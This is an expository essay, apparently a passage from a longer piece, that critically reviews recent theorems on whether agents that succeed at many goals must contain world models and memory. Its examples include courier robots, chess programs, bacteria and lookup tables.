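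The remedy is to offer a choice between the bet and a lottery ticket with a known chance of winning. If there are ten tickets, with chances of 5, 15, 25 percent and so on up to 95, an optimal agent chooses the bet on heads over six of the tickets when *p* is 0.6, and over nine when *p* is 0.9. Von Neumann and Morgenstern measured utilities similarly, by finding the gamble that an agent considers equivalent to an outcome. Nayebi proves that with *K* tickets, the average squared error of the resulting estimates is at most 2*δ̄* + 1/(4*K*²). With ten tickets and an average regret of 1 percent, the typical error is at most 0.15.

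The either-or goals in the fully observed case don't need lottery tickets because they involve many attempts at the same transition, and varying *k* has the same effect as varying the ticket.

### What an agent has to remember

An agent that sees only part of its environment may have to remember what it saw earlier. Suppose a red light means that a door further on is probably locked, and a green light means it is probably open. If the agent's memory is the same after both lights, it will bet the same way on the door in both cases, and one of those bets will be wrong.

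Nayebi's memory theorem gives a lower bound on the regret that results from failing to distinguish histories. If an agent is tested on pairs of histories that end with the same observation, and in a fraction *q* of the tests its memory doesn't distinguish the two histories although they call for opposite bets with a margin of at least *γ*, then its average regret is at least *q* × *c*/2. With *γ* = 0.25 and *q* = 0.3, the bound is 10 percent, so an agent with lower average regret must confuse such histories in less than 30 percent of the tests.

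Wentworth's theorem about memory requires an exactly optimal regulator that stores as little as possible. Nayebi's requires neither, but it proves only that the agent must remember distinctions that reverse a fairly confident bet. The agent may also store any amount of useless information.

In *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026) proved a similar result for an agent that must work out which of several environments it is in. They note that the agent in earlier theorems about world models receives the task or the change in its environment as an input, whereas their agent sees only its own history.

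A courier robot might work in two buildings with identical lobbies, where the lifts are to the left in one and to the right in the other. Yamin and colleagues proved that if every nearly optimal policy is likely to pass through the lobby, and the best actions there differ between the buildings, a nearly optimal robot's memory must differ too. Suppose the robot always reaches the lobby at step 5, a wrong turn reduces its reward by at least one unit, and each step multiplies the value of later rewards by 0.9. If the buildings are equally common and the robot's total reward is within 0.1 of the best possible in both, someone who read its memory in the lobby could guess the building correctly at least 83 percent of the time.

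This distinguishes the buildings without describing either of them. As Yamin and colleagues point out, it doesn't follow that one can decode the transition probabilities from the robot's memory. To prove that one can, they also assume that the memory is sufficient to predict the value of each action for a set of one-step test goals. These values are averages over the possible next states, so the memory must already contain predictions about what each action will do. The result shows how to turn those predictions into a model of the local dynamics, but it doesn't derive the predictions from the robot's success at its original goals.

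### Emotion and modularity

According to Nayebi's abstract, an agent that performs well on a mixture of tasks must have persistent variables resembling "core primitives associated with emotion". The corollary behind this claim is much weaker. It concerns what Nayebi calls regimes, situations that look the same at the moment but call for opposite bets. The memory of an agent with low regret must usually distinguish these regimes when the difference matters.

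The corollary follows almost immediately from the memory theorem, and things that have nothing to do with emotion can satisfy its conditions. One example would be a delivery robot that remembers whether it is in a country where people drive on the left. The corollary doesn't require the variable to influence attention or learning, to affect behaviour across many tasks, or to make anything good or bad for the agent. Nayebi writes that such variables "can be viewed as analogous" to the ones that affective neuroscientists study, and denies that he is committed to any theory of emotion. The analogy may be worth exploring, but the theorem supports it no more than it supports an analogy with a map or a calendar.

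The abstract also mentions "informational modularity". The corresponding corollary states that if the tests come in several groups, an agent with low regret must remember the relevant distinctions for each group. A single network without separate modules could do this. Wentworth's agent-like structure problem concerns modules in a stronger sense, meaning separate parts that exchange information only through certain inputs and outputs.

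### Whether extractable information is a model the agent uses

Richens and colleagues make clear that their theorem proves only that the agent's policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses that model, for example to plan. An observer computes the model by giving the agent many goals and noting its first action each time. The agent needn't store the resulting numbers internally.

By weighing an apple against a series of standard weights on a pair of scales, we can find that it weighs 150 grams, but the scales only tip one way or the other and contain no representation of that weight. Similarly, an agent that chooses correctly between "at most *k*" and "more than *k*" for every *k* might have a separate disposition for each choice, without representing the quantity we can infer from them.

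One important difference is that the apple is on the scales while we weigh it, whereas the robot beeps or flashes before it has ever pushed the door. Whatever makes it choose correctly must already be inside it, so the conclusion is stronger than an as-if representation. Richens and colleagues contrast their theorem with Savage's, which lets us assign beliefs and utilities even to an agent that acts purely at random. Those beliefs need not relate to the real environment, whereas the probabilities their method extracts must be close to the true ones.

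The theorem therefore concerns what information the agent contains, not how that information is organized. Suppose someone altered whatever makes the robot choose as it does when *k* is 7. If the robot uses a model in the ordinary sense, it plans with a single estimate of how often the door opens, and altering that estimate would change its behaviour for every goal involving the door. If it instead has a separate disposition for each goal, it uses no such model, and the alteration would change only its choice when *k* is 7.

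Researchers who study the insides of neural networks find a pattern of activity that seems to represent the state of the world, alter it, and check whether the network behaves as if the world had changed. Richens and colleagues warn that this can be circular because, given the 2024 theorem, expecting the network to respond competently to such changes comes close to assuming that it has a causal world model. They also acknowledge that examining the inside may reveal knowledge that their own method would miss, for instance when an agent understands its environment but plans badly.

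They conclude more broadly that there is no "model-free" path to general agents, meaning a way to train capable agents without a world model. The roboticist Rodney Brooks had argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model, and that intelligent behaviour can emerge without internal representations. The theorem counts against the hope that model-free agents could be generally capable while knowing less about the world. But it still allows agents to be trained without an explicit model, and never to build one that they consult.

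### Goals as inputs

These theorems take the agent's goals as given. Richens and colleagues describe their result as the missing third inference alongside planning and inverse reinforcement learning. Planning derives a policy from a world model and a goal, and inverse reinforcement learning infers the goal from a policy and a world model. Their method infers the world model from a policy and a goal, so it works only if we already know which goal the agent is pursuing.

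This avoids the problem that any behaviour maximizes some utility function. Success at "reach the door, then open it" is a fact about the environment, and nobody can redefine it afterwards to fit what the robot did. But the theorem gains this advantage by assuming goal-directed behaviour, so it doesn't explain why a system would have goals of its own. It also doesn't establish whether a competent system must represent its goals separately from its knowledge.

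The assumption suits AI systems that follow instructions, because they receive their goals as inputs. It suits people less well, since someone may refuse an experimenter's request to push a door ten times and still know how often it sticks.

### How wide competence has to be

The 2025 theorem is stated for every goal up to a certain depth, but Richens and colleagues note that the proof uses far fewer. For each transition, the observer needs about one goal for each value of *k*. An environment with 20 states and 5 actions has 2,000 possible transitions, so with a hundred attempts per goal, the observer needs about 200,000 goals. Each goal is also long when written out in full. For example, "at most *k* openings in ten pushes" and "more than *k*" together cover 1,024 sequences of openings and failures.

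These goals amount to questions about probabilities. An agent that achieves them must know the answers, so it is unsurprising that we can find out what it knows. The theorem is more interesting if competence at ordinary goals implies competence at these artificial ones. That is plausible for an agent that plans, but it is an empirical question for any other kind. Richens and colleagues suspect that other sets of tasks would also suffice, and leave the search for them to future work.

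Narrow competence requires much less of a world model. *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* (Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues, 2026) describes an environment with a hidden bit that the agent observes through a noisy sensor. One action resets the bit at random and the other leaves it alone. An agent that can leave the bit alone for as long as it likes can keep collecting readings and reach infinitely many degrees of confidence about the bit, so a complete model of the environment needs infinitely many states. But a controller that always resets the bit after leaving it alone once or twice collects only a few readings before each reset, so a model with finitely many states can predict everything that happens between that controller and the environment.

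Baltieri and colleagues conclude that we should ask what a model represents. A compact model learned from an agent's usual behaviour may describe the agent and its environment together, and fail to predict what would happen if the agent did something unusual. The theorem of Richens and colleagues concerns a complete model, which covers unusual actions too, and this is why the theorem requires such varied goals.

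The assumption that the agent can get from any state to any other is also restrictive, because it excludes environments where mistakes are permanent, such as breaking a vase or dying. The proof needs this assumption because the agent has to attempt the same transition repeatedly.

### The chess program, the cell and the lookup table

A chess program contains an explicit model of the rules because its programmers put one there. The theorem doesn't imply that it has one, because its only goal is to win. Suppose we extended the program to accept any goal about the course of many games against the same opponent. The opponent's replies would be the uncertain part of its environment, so it would face goals such as getting the opponent to answer a certain opening in a certain way more than seven times in ten. To do well at these, it would need to know how this opponent plays. A program that always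 assumes the best reply would often fail, even if it played chess well.

An *E. coli* cell doesn't accept goals either, and it senses only the chemicals around it, so the theorems about memory fit it better. The reasoning used by Nayebi and by Yamin and colleagues implies that a cell that usually runs and tumbles at the right times must carry some trace of the earlier sugar concentration. Unlike Wentworth's argument for the same conclusion, this doesn't require the cell to be perfect. But it shows only that the cell distinguishes rising from falling concentrations, which is much less than a model of what each action would do.

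A rock doesn't satisfy the conditions under any reasonable interpretation. It fails at nearly all the goals we give it, and we can't make it count as competent by choosing a utility function that favours sitting still. A thermostat accepts a goal of sorts through its dial, but it can't receive a goal with several steps.

The lookup table is harder to exclude, because a table that lists a good action for every combination of goal and history meets the conditions as fully as a planner does. An observer could give it the either-or goals and extract the same transition probabilities. None of these theorems limits the agent's size, so even an enormous table qualifies. Whoever or whatever filled in the table must have had information about the environment, and that information is now spread across the rows, but the table never combines it to predict anything.
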